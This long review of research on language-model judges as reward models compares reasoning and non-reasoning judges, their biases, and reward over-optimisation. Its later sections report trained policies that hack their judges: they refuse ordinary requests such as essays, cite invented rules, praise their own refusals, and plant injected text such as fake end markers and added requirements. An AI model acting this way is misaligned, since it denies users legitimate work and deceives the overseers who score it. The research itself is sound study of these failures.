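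The non-reasoning judges in this experiment were chat models told to answer immediately. Developers who don't want a reasoning judge would more likely use a scalar reward model, which is a stronger alternative. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, had the top score of 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger reasoning model from the same year, scored 79.5% overall but beat Skywork-Reward-V2 in maths, by 89.8% to 77.6%.

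### Where reasoning helps less

In the cases that *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examines, reasoning improved verdicts on maths and code, where the judge had steps to check, but made little difference on simple factual questions. It sometimes made verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually helped on Chinese legal tasks, which also require careful checking.

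Stronger models seem to gain less from reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) found that turning on a model's built-in reasoning substantially improved small and mid-sized judges but left the strongest ones about the same. This may be because the required output included a long structured rationale, so judges wrote out reasons even with built-in reasoning off. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the written explanation, verdicts became less consistent overall, but the best judges did about as well or better on hard comparisons.

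The clearest case of reasoning lowering accuracy comes from judging fiction. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. They kept only pairs in which the story with more upvotes was posted later, so it hadn't had more time to collect them. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. They then trained judges on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 others.

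Scalar judges and judges that named the winner immediately both agreed with the reference labels about 78% of the time. Judges trained to reason first agreed 72% of the time, or 74% with larger models. Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgements of how good a story is.

*LitBench* doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of how its judges learned to reason. The judges were trained to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which itself agreed with the upvotes only 70% of the time when prompted as a judge, so they may have learned its preferences along with its reasoning. They weren't trained with reinforcement learning on their verdicts, a method that helped Raychev and colleagues' story judge far more than distillation did. *LitBench* is therefore good evidence against distilled reasoning for judging creative writing, but weaker evidence against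 reasoning in general.

*Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) reports a similar reversal in constitutional law, where open-weight reasoning models did worse than mid-sized models that don't reason. Logically irrelevant details swayed all 19 models in the study. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges were different models, so differences in their training may explain the gap.

### Do reasoning judges have weaker biases?

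Accuracy counts all errors equally, but the errors a policy can exploit are systematic, such as a preference for longer answers or a more confident tone. In the most careful of the recent bias studies, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from pairs of answers that people had labelled and added one distraction at a time. To test for a bias towards confident tone, for example, they had a language model rewrite the worse answer to sound more certain and the better one to sound less certain. A second model then checked that the better answer was still better.

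Their measure separates bias from lack of ability by counting only pairs that the judge originally got right:

bias sensitivity = correct verdicts that become wrong after the change / all originally correct verdicts

The table shows this share, in percent, for four of the 12 biases and five of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
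| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (chat model) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 25.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version (scalar) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | not applicable |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias, because the three reasoning models did better than most of the other judges that give verdicts in words. Their results support this well for position bias but poorly for the other biases. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a chat model of similar strength, changed its verdict far more often than the reasoning models when the answers swapped places, but it did about as well or better on length, formatting and tone. Many of the judges that did badly were small or old, so the reasoning models' overall advantage may come from general ability.

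Reasoning looks more helpful when the same model is tested with and without it. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, when the answers changed places, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 91.3% of the time with reasoning and 83.4% without. When a model padded out the worse answer, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%. These figures measure consistency, and a more accurate judge tends to be more consistent anyway, so they partly repeat the accuracy result.

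*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured bias towards markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. People preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking for a chain of thought reduced the measured bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for another judge. This was the most consistent improvement of any method in the study, but a large bias remained.

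### One rule or fifty-seven

Reasoning judges must often apply a long list of criteria, and its length can change their verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 500 conversations and 57 rules based on OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each model checked every rule separately, then the whole list at once. The two methods should agree, because a conversation that breaks any one rule fails the whole list.

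Checking a conversation against one rule at a time often gave a different result from checking it against the whole list at once. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant answers that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57. The two methods disagreed in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules and in 40–80% when it had 57.

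Part of this increase comes from the number of separate checks. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2% of them, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 57 rules is 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or about 68%. But this doesn't explain why the judges also became more lenient on individual rules when they were given the full list. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency.

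Making judges give a verdict on every rule before the overall one didn't reliably help. Consistency improved for three models and got worse for two. Their overall verdicts almost always matched the lists they had just written, so the judges must have excused the violation while considering the individual rule. In an example on Liao and colleagues' project page, an assistant tells a "buzzed" user to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged this to be encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but "encouraging safe behavior" when it checked all 57 rules.

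Training worked better. Using GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B for agreeing with its own separate checks cut the share of conversations it judged inconsistently from 71% to 38%. Its reasoning also grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200. Rewriting the rules to state their priorities and exceptions helped too. These results measure whether a judge agrees with itself, and the separate verdicts may sometimes be too strict. Even so, a policy in training can exploit a judge that is lenient towards only some bad answers.

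### Why a good test score may not carry over to training

A fixed test contains only answers collected before training began, whereas the policy's answers change as it trains. A flaw in the judge that affects none of the test pairs does not lower its test accuracy, but the policy may still learn to exploit it.

Two judges with the same accuracy can also have very different flaws. Suppose each gets 100 of 1,000 pairs wrong. One judge's errors fall on closely matched pairs and follow no pattern, so they largely cancel out over many updates. The other's errors always favour a confident tone, so they keep pushing the policy in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues found two scalar judges with almost identical accuracy on the unaltered pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but the added distractions overturned 11.4% of one judge's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

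Experiments with policies confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the resulting policy's performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and equally accurate reward models could produce quite different policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with training results among the top models.

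RewardBench 2 is better at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the choices. They also trained policies against 17 reward models using PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older relative of GRPO. Low benchmark scores were some indication that the policy would turn out poorly, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy and its training prompts. Some high scorers barely improved the policy, mostly because they had started from a different model than the policy. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 aren't directly comparable, but a ten-point gain, such as Jayarao and colleagues found from reasoning, could easily fall within a range that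 wide and make no difference to the policy.

Better-designed tests can predict more. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured how badly 14 reward models over-optimised on maths problems when choosing among up to 1,024 answers. They fitted one curve to the true quality of the chosen answers and another to the reward model's score, then calculated

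γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve

A γ of zero means that the score tracked real quality throughout. The team then tried 16 kinds of fixed test to see which could predict γ. Accuracy on maths pairs in RewardBench's own style explained only 1–3% of the variation in γ. Those pairs matched a human-written solution with a wrong one by GPT-4, and the human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could often tell them apart without checking the maths. Tests with three right and three wrong solutions from various models explained 84–94% of the variation when the team measured true quality by whether answers were correct.

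Much of the problem therefore comes from how people choose the test pairs. But the tests that best predicted γ weren't always the best at predicting how well a policy did after PPO, and Kim and colleagues advise against designing a benchmark around γ alone. Fourteen models is also a small sample for comparing 16 designs, and maths has clear right answers that most judging tasks lack. None of the 14 was a reasoning judge, and a reasoning judge might misjudge different answers than a scalar model does.

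## What happened when policies were trained against each kind of judge?

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale published a large experiment that trained policies against both kinds of judge. Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge learned to game it, while policies trained against the better reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge. But that advantage disappeared when the reasoning judges had not learned to reason from the gold judge, so reasoning alone does not explain the result.

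### One gold judge and many training judges

The experiment uses a design that Gao and colleagues introduced, which treats a strong model's scores as the truth. The strong model, or gold judge, is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The training judges are smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which the team trained to reproduce the gold judge's scores from 0 to 9.

The non-reasoning judges have 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and output a score directly. The reasoning judges have 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters and were trained by distillation from the gold judge, then by reinforcement learning. Both kinds were trained to match the gold judge's scores, but only the reasoning judges were also trained on its reasoning.

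The team trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, each policy answered 1,000 prompts that it hadn't trained on, and the training judge and the gold judge each scored the answers.

The gold judge in Gao and colleagues' older study was a scalar reward model, but gpt-oss-120b follows written instructions, and an answer can contain text that looks like instructions. Liu and colleagues saw policies exploit this in preliminary runs, so their scoring prompt marks where the answer begins and ends, and tells the judge to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor.

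### Judges that score at once

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top mark, 9, from their training judge. But by the end of training, the gold judge's scores showed severe reward hacking in all of them, even those trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was about eight times the size of the smallest. Larger judges delayed the decline in gold-judge scores and let policies reach a higher peak first, much as in Gao and colleagues' results.

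A policy whose reward is already nearly perfect can still change substantially over differences as small as a twentieth of a point. This is because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, which magnifies any small differences that remain.

A KL penalty didn't help, as Gao and colleagues had also found. Liu and colleagues tried one when training the Llama policy against their largest non-reasoning judge, at weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every run showed similar reward hacking.

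A study of maths answers, which can be checked without a gold judge, supports the finding about size. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school problems, with GRPO and no KL penalty. The reward came from a language model that read the problem and solution and judged whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first or seeing the reference answer. The table shows the results for the half-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before this training. The middle columns give the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

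| Judge | False positives before training | False positives, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each model family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Size wasn't the only factor, since the last three judges are about equally large but their results differed widely. None of the judges made the policy detectably better at maths. This is partly because training was short, since rewarding this policy directly for correct answers didn't produce a detectable gain either. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about 5 points, and no judge produced a comparable gain.

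Wang's runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps, so they don't show whether the 7-billion-parameter judge would have resisted over-optimisation in training as long as Liu and colleagues'. They also don't test the effect of reasoning, because none of the judges reasoned before scoring.

### Judges that reason first

The policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges again reached nearly the highest possible training score. This time the gold score kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

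Liu and colleagues took the sudden climb as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. When they read the answers, they found that the strategy was to write text that deceived both the training judge and the gold judge. The late rise therefore counts as success by the experiment's own measure, even though the policies failed by any ordinary standard. The slower gains before it are more likely to reflect real improvement, but the gold score can't confirm this because the policies fooled the gold judge so easily later in the same runs.

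The sharp turn also means that an experiment's conclusion can depend heavily on when it stops. Someone who had ended these runs at step 600 would have reported a modest, steady gain and nothing strange.

The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, didn't produce this pattern. Under the gold judge, policies trained against it peaked higher and then declined less severely than those trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size. Their training scores also rose more slowly, but all eventually became very high, so reasoning delayed the gaming of this judge without preventing it.

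A reasoning judge helped little without the right training. The baseline judge was the original Qwen3-4B, which reasoned but had no fine-tuning for the job. Its scores for the policies soon rose, but the gold judge's scores showed only limited improvement. These rose much more when policies were trained against a judge of the same size that had learned from the gold judge.

Other prompted judges produced similar results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had judges check medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, and trained policies on the results with GRPO. It compared three formats: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. Across two policies, two judges and four test sets, verdict-then-critique led or tied for the lead in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the other two formats each did so in three.

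This result is puzzling because a language model writes from left to right, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't change it. Any real benefit must come from the prompt, perhaps because a judge told to justify its verdict decides differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that putting the critique first may also do harm, because a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. The advantage of putting the critique last was indeed strongest with their weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On one science test, policies trained against this judge scored 0.371 with the critique first, 0.398 with no critique and 0.414 with the critique last.

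Many of the other differences were about a hundredth of a point or less, too small to rank the formats confidently. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, is a reasoning model and may have reasoned internally before answering in all three formats. These results are therefore mainly evidence that asking an untrained judge to explain itself first does not reliably produce a better policy, and they provide little evidence about judges trained to reason.

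### Taking the gold judge's reasoning away

Unlike the direct-scoring judges, the reasoning judges in the main comparison wrote out their reasoning before scoring and had learned that reasoning from the gold judge. Three further experiments help separate the effects of these two differences.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. These judges still reasoned before scoring, and their rewards depended on the gold scores, but they never saw the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against them scored high with the training judge and poorly with the gold judge, as did policies trained against non-reasoning judges. Reasoning judges without distilled reasoning also did worse in Raychev and colleagues' experiment on creative writing.

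This is the most informative of the ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time). It kept the reasoning, the model size and the gold scores but removed the imitation of the gold judge's thinking, and the benefit disappeared. In this set-up, a judge that learns its own way of reaching the right scores apparently resists over-optimisation no better than one that scores directly.

A second experiment did roughly the reverse, giving a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge guidance from the gold judge. For each prompt, the gold judge wrote a rubric based on the user's instruction and the scoring rules. The non-reasoning judge received these rubrics both while it learned to score and while it trained the policies, but the policies still hacked it.

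The gold judge writes its rubrics before seeing any answer, and they list what a good answer to the prompt should contain. Its reasoning is about a particular answer and records how the judge responds to anything odd in it. A judge trained to imitate the gold judge can learn those responses from the reasoning but not from the rubrics.

The third experiment varied the amount of reasoning. gpt-oss-120b can run at low, medium or high effort, and the main experiment had used high. The team trained two more 8-billion-parameter judges on its low- and medium-effort reasoning. Policies trained against the low-effort judge, whose reasoning averaged 43 tokens, reached high training scores soonest and showed the worst reward hacking. The medium-effort judge, which averaged 200 tokens, produced better policies, and the improvement was clearest in the policy that started from Qwen2.5. On average, neither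 judge's policies matched those trained against the high-effort judge, which averaged 982 tokens.

Thinking for longer may make a judge better, but longer reasoning also gives it more of the gold judge's thinking to copy, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The training data also differed. To make the comparison fairer, the team kept only the low- and medium-effort examples where the gold judge reached the same decision as it had at high effort. That left about 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and 165,000 for the medium-effort one, compared with 164,000 at high effort.

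### Nearly the same agreement, opposite results

Before training any policies, the team measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers. They used a standard statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Multiplied by 100, the agreement measure is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A judge that scores 90 disagrees with the gold judge a tenth as much as expected by chance. The table shows each judge's score alongside the results of training policies against that judge.

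| Training judge | Reasons first? | Agreement with gold | Policies under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | No | 87.82 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14 billion, with gold judge's rubrics | No | 89.72 | Severe reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 85.10 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 85.99 | Severe reward hacking |
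| 8 billion, low-effort reasoning | Yes | 79.88 | Reward hacking, worse than at medium effort |
| 8 billion, medium-effort reasoning | Yes | 85.99 | Better, but below high effort |
| 4 billion, high-effort reasoning | Yes | 85.94 | Score keeps rising |
| 8 billion, high-effort reasoning | Yes | 89.34 | Score keeps rising |

Agreement barely predicts the results in the last column. The judge with the highest agreement, 89.72, led to severe reward hacking. Policies also hacked the plain 14-billion-parameter judge, while those trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge with distilled reasoning kept improving, even though that judge had lower agreement. At 4 billion parameters, distillation added only 0.84 points of agreement but reversed the result. Two of the 8-billion-parameter judges had the same agreement, 85.99, but the one that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning produced better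 policies.

Agreement and policy quality rose together across the three levels of effort, but this relationship no longer holds once the comparison includes judges that learned in different ways. A developer who compared only those three levels would think the fixed test worked well.

This goes against a guess by Gao and colleagues that two judges with the same loss on held-out comparisons would resist optimisation equally well, whatever their combination of size and training data. They found weak evidence for it, but their judges were all scalar models trained in the same way on labels from the same source, so judges with equal losses may also have had similar flaws. Liu and colleagues' judges differ in how they reach a score, so they can more easily agree on ordinary answers while disagreeing on strange ones.

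The contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning judges also held for pairwise comparison. The team trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to predict which of two answers the gold judge would prefer. The non-reasoning judge was right 90.0% of the time and the reasoning judge 94.8%. They then trained the Llama policy against each. When the gold judge evaluated the resulting policies, the one trained against the reasoning judge did very well, and the one trained against the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking.

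The pairwise result makes it less likely that the main result is a quirk of scoring from 0 to 9. But it rests on one policy and one size of judge, because pairwise training took about six times as long. The reasoning judge also made only about half as many errors as the non-reasoning judge, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of accuracy as cleanly as the pointwise comparisons do.

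### When the teacher also marks the exam

There are two ways to explain why the gold judge's reasoning mattered so much. Liu and colleagues favour the idea that it gives finer-grained supervision. The training judge can learn from the reasoning what is wrong with an answer as well as that it deserves a 4, and this should help it judge answers unlike any in its training data more accurately.

The other explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its blind spots. A trick that works on the training judge is then likely to work on the gold judge too, so the gold score rises when it ought to fall. A non-reasoning judge, or one that developed its own reasoning, has different blind spots. Tricks that fool it are less likely to fool the gold judge, so reward hacking shows up as a fall in the gold score.

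Both explanations fit the ablations, since both predict that a judge without the gold judge's reasoning will do worse by the gold judge's scores. They differ on whether the highly scored answers should be good, as they should if the reasoning judges had simply learned better standards. In the runs the team inspected, those answers were deceptive, which points to shared blind spots, at least for the steep late climb. Better standards could still explain the slower gains earlier on and the milder decline with the smallest reasoning judge.

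The judges' weaknesses may not all come from imitation, however. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to train any of these judges, also gave the Llama policy's answers high scores. Some weaknesses seem to be common to many language models, so a judge may have them whichever model it learned from.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) studies a simpler version of the problem, which it calls preference leakage. Three strong language models each generate training data for student models, then act as judges and compare the students in pairs. The study measures how far each judge favours the student trained on that judge's data. Liu and colleagues' setup adds a step. The gold judge teaches the training judge, whose scores are used to train the policy, and the gold judge then evaluates the policy. The policy never imitates the gold judge's writing, but for up to 1,200 steps it adapts to a training judge that does.

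The non-reasoning judges were also trained on the gold judge's labels, which gave them some of the same advantage, but they were not trained on its reasoning. This makes the comparison between the two kinds of judge uneven, and adding more policies or prompts wouldn't fix that.

A fairer test would use one model to teach the judges and an unrelated model, or human readers, to evaluate the policies. Liu and colleagues used a single gold judge throughout, and all their training judges came from the Qwen3 family, so the size of the reasoning judges' advantage might change with a different gold judge or model family. It would also help to test a strong teacher whose preferences differ from the evaluator's. A training judge could still learn from it to examine answers carefully, but if the judge copied the teacher's mistakes, that would no longer raise the policy's score so easily.

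## Were the answers that reasoning judges rewarded any good?

By the end of training, the Llama policy's answers were almost useless to the people asking, although both the training judge and the gold judge scored them highly. Liu and colleagues at Meta read more than 100 answers from the policy trained against their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused an ordinary request, cited a made-up rule that forbade it, and then praised its own refusal.

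### The essay that the policy refused to write

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 training steps, the policy replied that the platform's rules didn't let it write essays or any other text. It offered to help with research or study tips instead.

The refusal took only a few lines, and the rest of the answer was aimed at the judge. The policy wrote a line suggesting that its answer had ended, then approved of the refusal in a comment that read like a reviewer's. It then stated the supposed rule, which banned essays, text of any requested length, and even advice about habits. The remaining lines repeated that the request broke this rule and that refusing was correct.

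No such rule existed. The scoring instructions list harmlessness among the things to consider, but they put carrying out the user's request first and don't forbid essays. Liu and colleagues describe the strategy as a mixture of needless refusal, inflated self-assessment and prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for instructions or information from someone else. A policy can invent a matching rule for any request with no knowledge of the subject, which probably helps explain why this one strategy took over.

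### How the gold judge went wrong

The paper prints the gold judge's reasoning about this answer. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, restated the request and noted that the policy ruled out a 350-word essay. It called the refusal correct and credited the answer for giving a clear reason and offering other help. It then cited a scoring rule that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for. A reply with no essay should have failed that test, but the judge reasoned that a refusal was the right response to a forbidden request. It found no adversarial content and gave the answer a 9, the top mark.

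The judge mistook a ban on essays that the policy had invented for a platform rule. The scoring prompt marked where the policy's answer began and ended, and the invented ban was between those markers. Most of the judge's assessment follows from this mistake, since a polite refusal would be a good answer if the platform really did ban essays. Reasoning for longer from the same false premise would have led to the same score.

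Developers train chat models to refuse requests that break their rules, so a judge built from such a model may too readily approve a refusal that cites a rule. The printed reasoning fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Stricter prompts didn't solve the problem. The original prompt already warned about answers written to win high scores. Liu and colleagues changed its format, content and structure, added rules aimed at this strategy, and put rules in the system message, which takes priority over the rest of the prompt. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the strategy, even though its developers had trained it with prompt injection in mind. This was a fairly easy test for the judge, because the policy had learned its strategy against the original prompt and couldn't adapt to the new ones.

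### The same answers fooled GPT-4.1

Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark with 250 creative writing requests and 500 hard prompts, which include software engineering and maths problems. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare each answer with one from a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. The judge, the scoring method and the mix of requests differ from those in the training experiment.

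The table gives scores in percent, where 50 means doing as well as the baseline. These scores include a statistical correction for style, such as length and formatting.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy trained against a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
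| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

Both policies started from a model with 8 billion parameters. Nemotron, a much larger model from the same family, scored far lower, so writing skill is very unlikely to explain the policies' results. Both policies also scored higher on creative writing than GPT-4.1's own answers. Without the style correction, the policy trained against the pairwise judge scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other model on the list. The other policy scored 85.6% and 34.4%.

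During training, the pairwise policy's reward was the share of other answers that it beat, so it could gain by making those answers look worse. It restated the user's request with added requirements that the user had never made and that its own answer met. It also added false signs that the text had ended and repeatedly praised its answer. As with the invented rule, the judge, GPT-4.1, was mistaken about who had written part of the text. It tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, which counted against the other answer.

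GPT-4.1 also reasoned before giving its verdict. For hard prompts, the benchmark's instructions have the judge write its own answer first and then compare both candidates with that answer. The pairwise policy still scored 86.2%. A judge can't determine from its own answer whether the user really asked for something extra.

The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 didn't reach this level on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. The evidence for strong transfer to GPT-4.1 therefore comes from two Llama policies. A policy that gets undeserved high scores from the gold judge won't necessarily get them from another judge.

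### What a rising gold score can show

Late in training against the reasoning judges, the gap between the training and gold judges' scores closed because both judges rated the same bad answers highly. A falling gold score is still a useful warning, so the finding of reward hacking against non-reasoning judges is still credible. But a rising gold score can mean either that the answers are improving or that both judges overrate them.

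The results therefore don't show that the reasoning judges produced better policies. Language models, rather than people, scored the finished policies. A policy trained against a non-reasoning judge and stopped when its gold score peaked might well be more useful than one that refuses to write essays.

One could defend the reasoning judges on the grounds that they matched the gold judge, the experiment's standard, more closely than the non-reasoning judges did. They kept agreeing with it even on answers quite unlike ordinary chat replies, where non-reasoning judges went wrong. Matching a better gold judge this closely might have led to better answers.

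That description is fair, but it may overstate how much the judges had learned. Once the policy used one strategy for almost every prompt, scoring its answers to 1,000 different prompts mostly tested whether the two judges agreed on that strategy.

Faithful copying also makes failure harder to notice, because a gold score that keeps rising gives a developer a reason to continue the run.

### Checking against known answers

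Problems with known answers allow a check that persuasive writing can't influence. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own judgements of its answers to grade-school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct one. Zhou then used DPO to make the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. The required short answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. A separate program compared its answers with the known results, but training didn't use these comparisons.

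After two rounds of training on the judge's verdicts, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's scores were not inflated, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts.

Other judges also accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers, although the policy had never trained against them. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters. A developer who used one of these models to check the original judge would have seen the two agree more often, even though the policy gave no more correct answers.

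There is a limit to how far a judge can overstate accuracy:

pass rate − accuracy = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

The difference cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. This policy began with 21% accuracy, so the maximum was 79 points, and the measured difference was 73.5. When the policy could reason before answering, it began with 84% accuracy, so the maximum was 16 points, and the difference was about 9. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

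Zhou's judge gave its score before its explanation, so it counts as a non-reasoning judge. It still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and reject answers if unsure. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept only a matching one. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers can match exactly, so it doesn't directly help with essays.

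A lenient judge can also teach a policy to guess. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model answering factual questions received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". At its default setting, a Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the answers that models gave before training, including many wrong ones. Guessing therefore scored 0.7 to 0.8 on average, more than saying "I don't know", and the models trained against this judge learned to answer every question.

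Even giving the judge the correct answer doesn't always prevent the problem. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a Qwen3-4B policy trained with rewards from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers with known ones without reasoning first. On questions from a separate test, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. Text matching can miss a correct paraphrase, but that can hardly explain so large a change. Using new questions wasn't enough to reveal the problem, because GPT-4o marked those answers too. Only one of the 16 runs in the sweep went wrong in this way.

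None of these three judges reasoned before giving a verdict. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is closer to Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, because it writes out its verdict and sometimes generates more than 4,096 tokens before reaching it. After training against this judge, the policy's chrF++ score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell by 17 points on a translation test for Indian languages. For translations into English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the source text instead of translating it. The policy may have lost this skill while training on other tasks, rather than learned to copy because the judge rewarded it, but either way only the separate translation test could show the loss.

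Judges don't always cause such damage. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out which facts had determined each decision, so the team knew the true quality of every explanation. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. The policy learned to cite nearly everything, and this reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a language model as the judge, the true score stayed level with that of a policy trained on the exact reward. The judge only identified which facts an explanation cited, and a program did the rest of the scoring, so a persuasive answer had much less room to influence its reward than it did under the open-ended 0-to-9 score in Liu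 and colleagues' experiment.

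## Why did a second experiment favour judges that do not reason?

Liu and colleagues at Meta found an advantage for reasoning judges, but Raychev and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test, but policies trained against their non-reasoning judges usually received higher ratings from it. Two members of the team, Lile and Rafailov, had earlier worked with Mahan and colleagues on one of the papers that argued for reasoning in judges.

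The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in so many ways. Their results most likely disagree because of how each team trained its judges and which gold judge it used.

### A gold judge trained on upvotes

The policies in this experiment wrote short stories. The human preferences came from LitBench, a collection of paired Reddit stories in which the one with more upvotes counts as better. Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story without reasoning. On 1,000 held-out pairs, this gold judge agreed with the upvotes 79% of the time. The team chose a judge that doesn't reason because it had to make many comparisons, and reasoning would have taken too much compute.

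The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. The team used these labels to train two smaller Qwen3 judges, one reasoning and one non-reasoning, at each of five sizes (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters). The non-reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. The reasoning judges had no reasoning to imitate, because the gold judge writes none. They learned through GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the gold judge's verdict, whatever reasoning they used.

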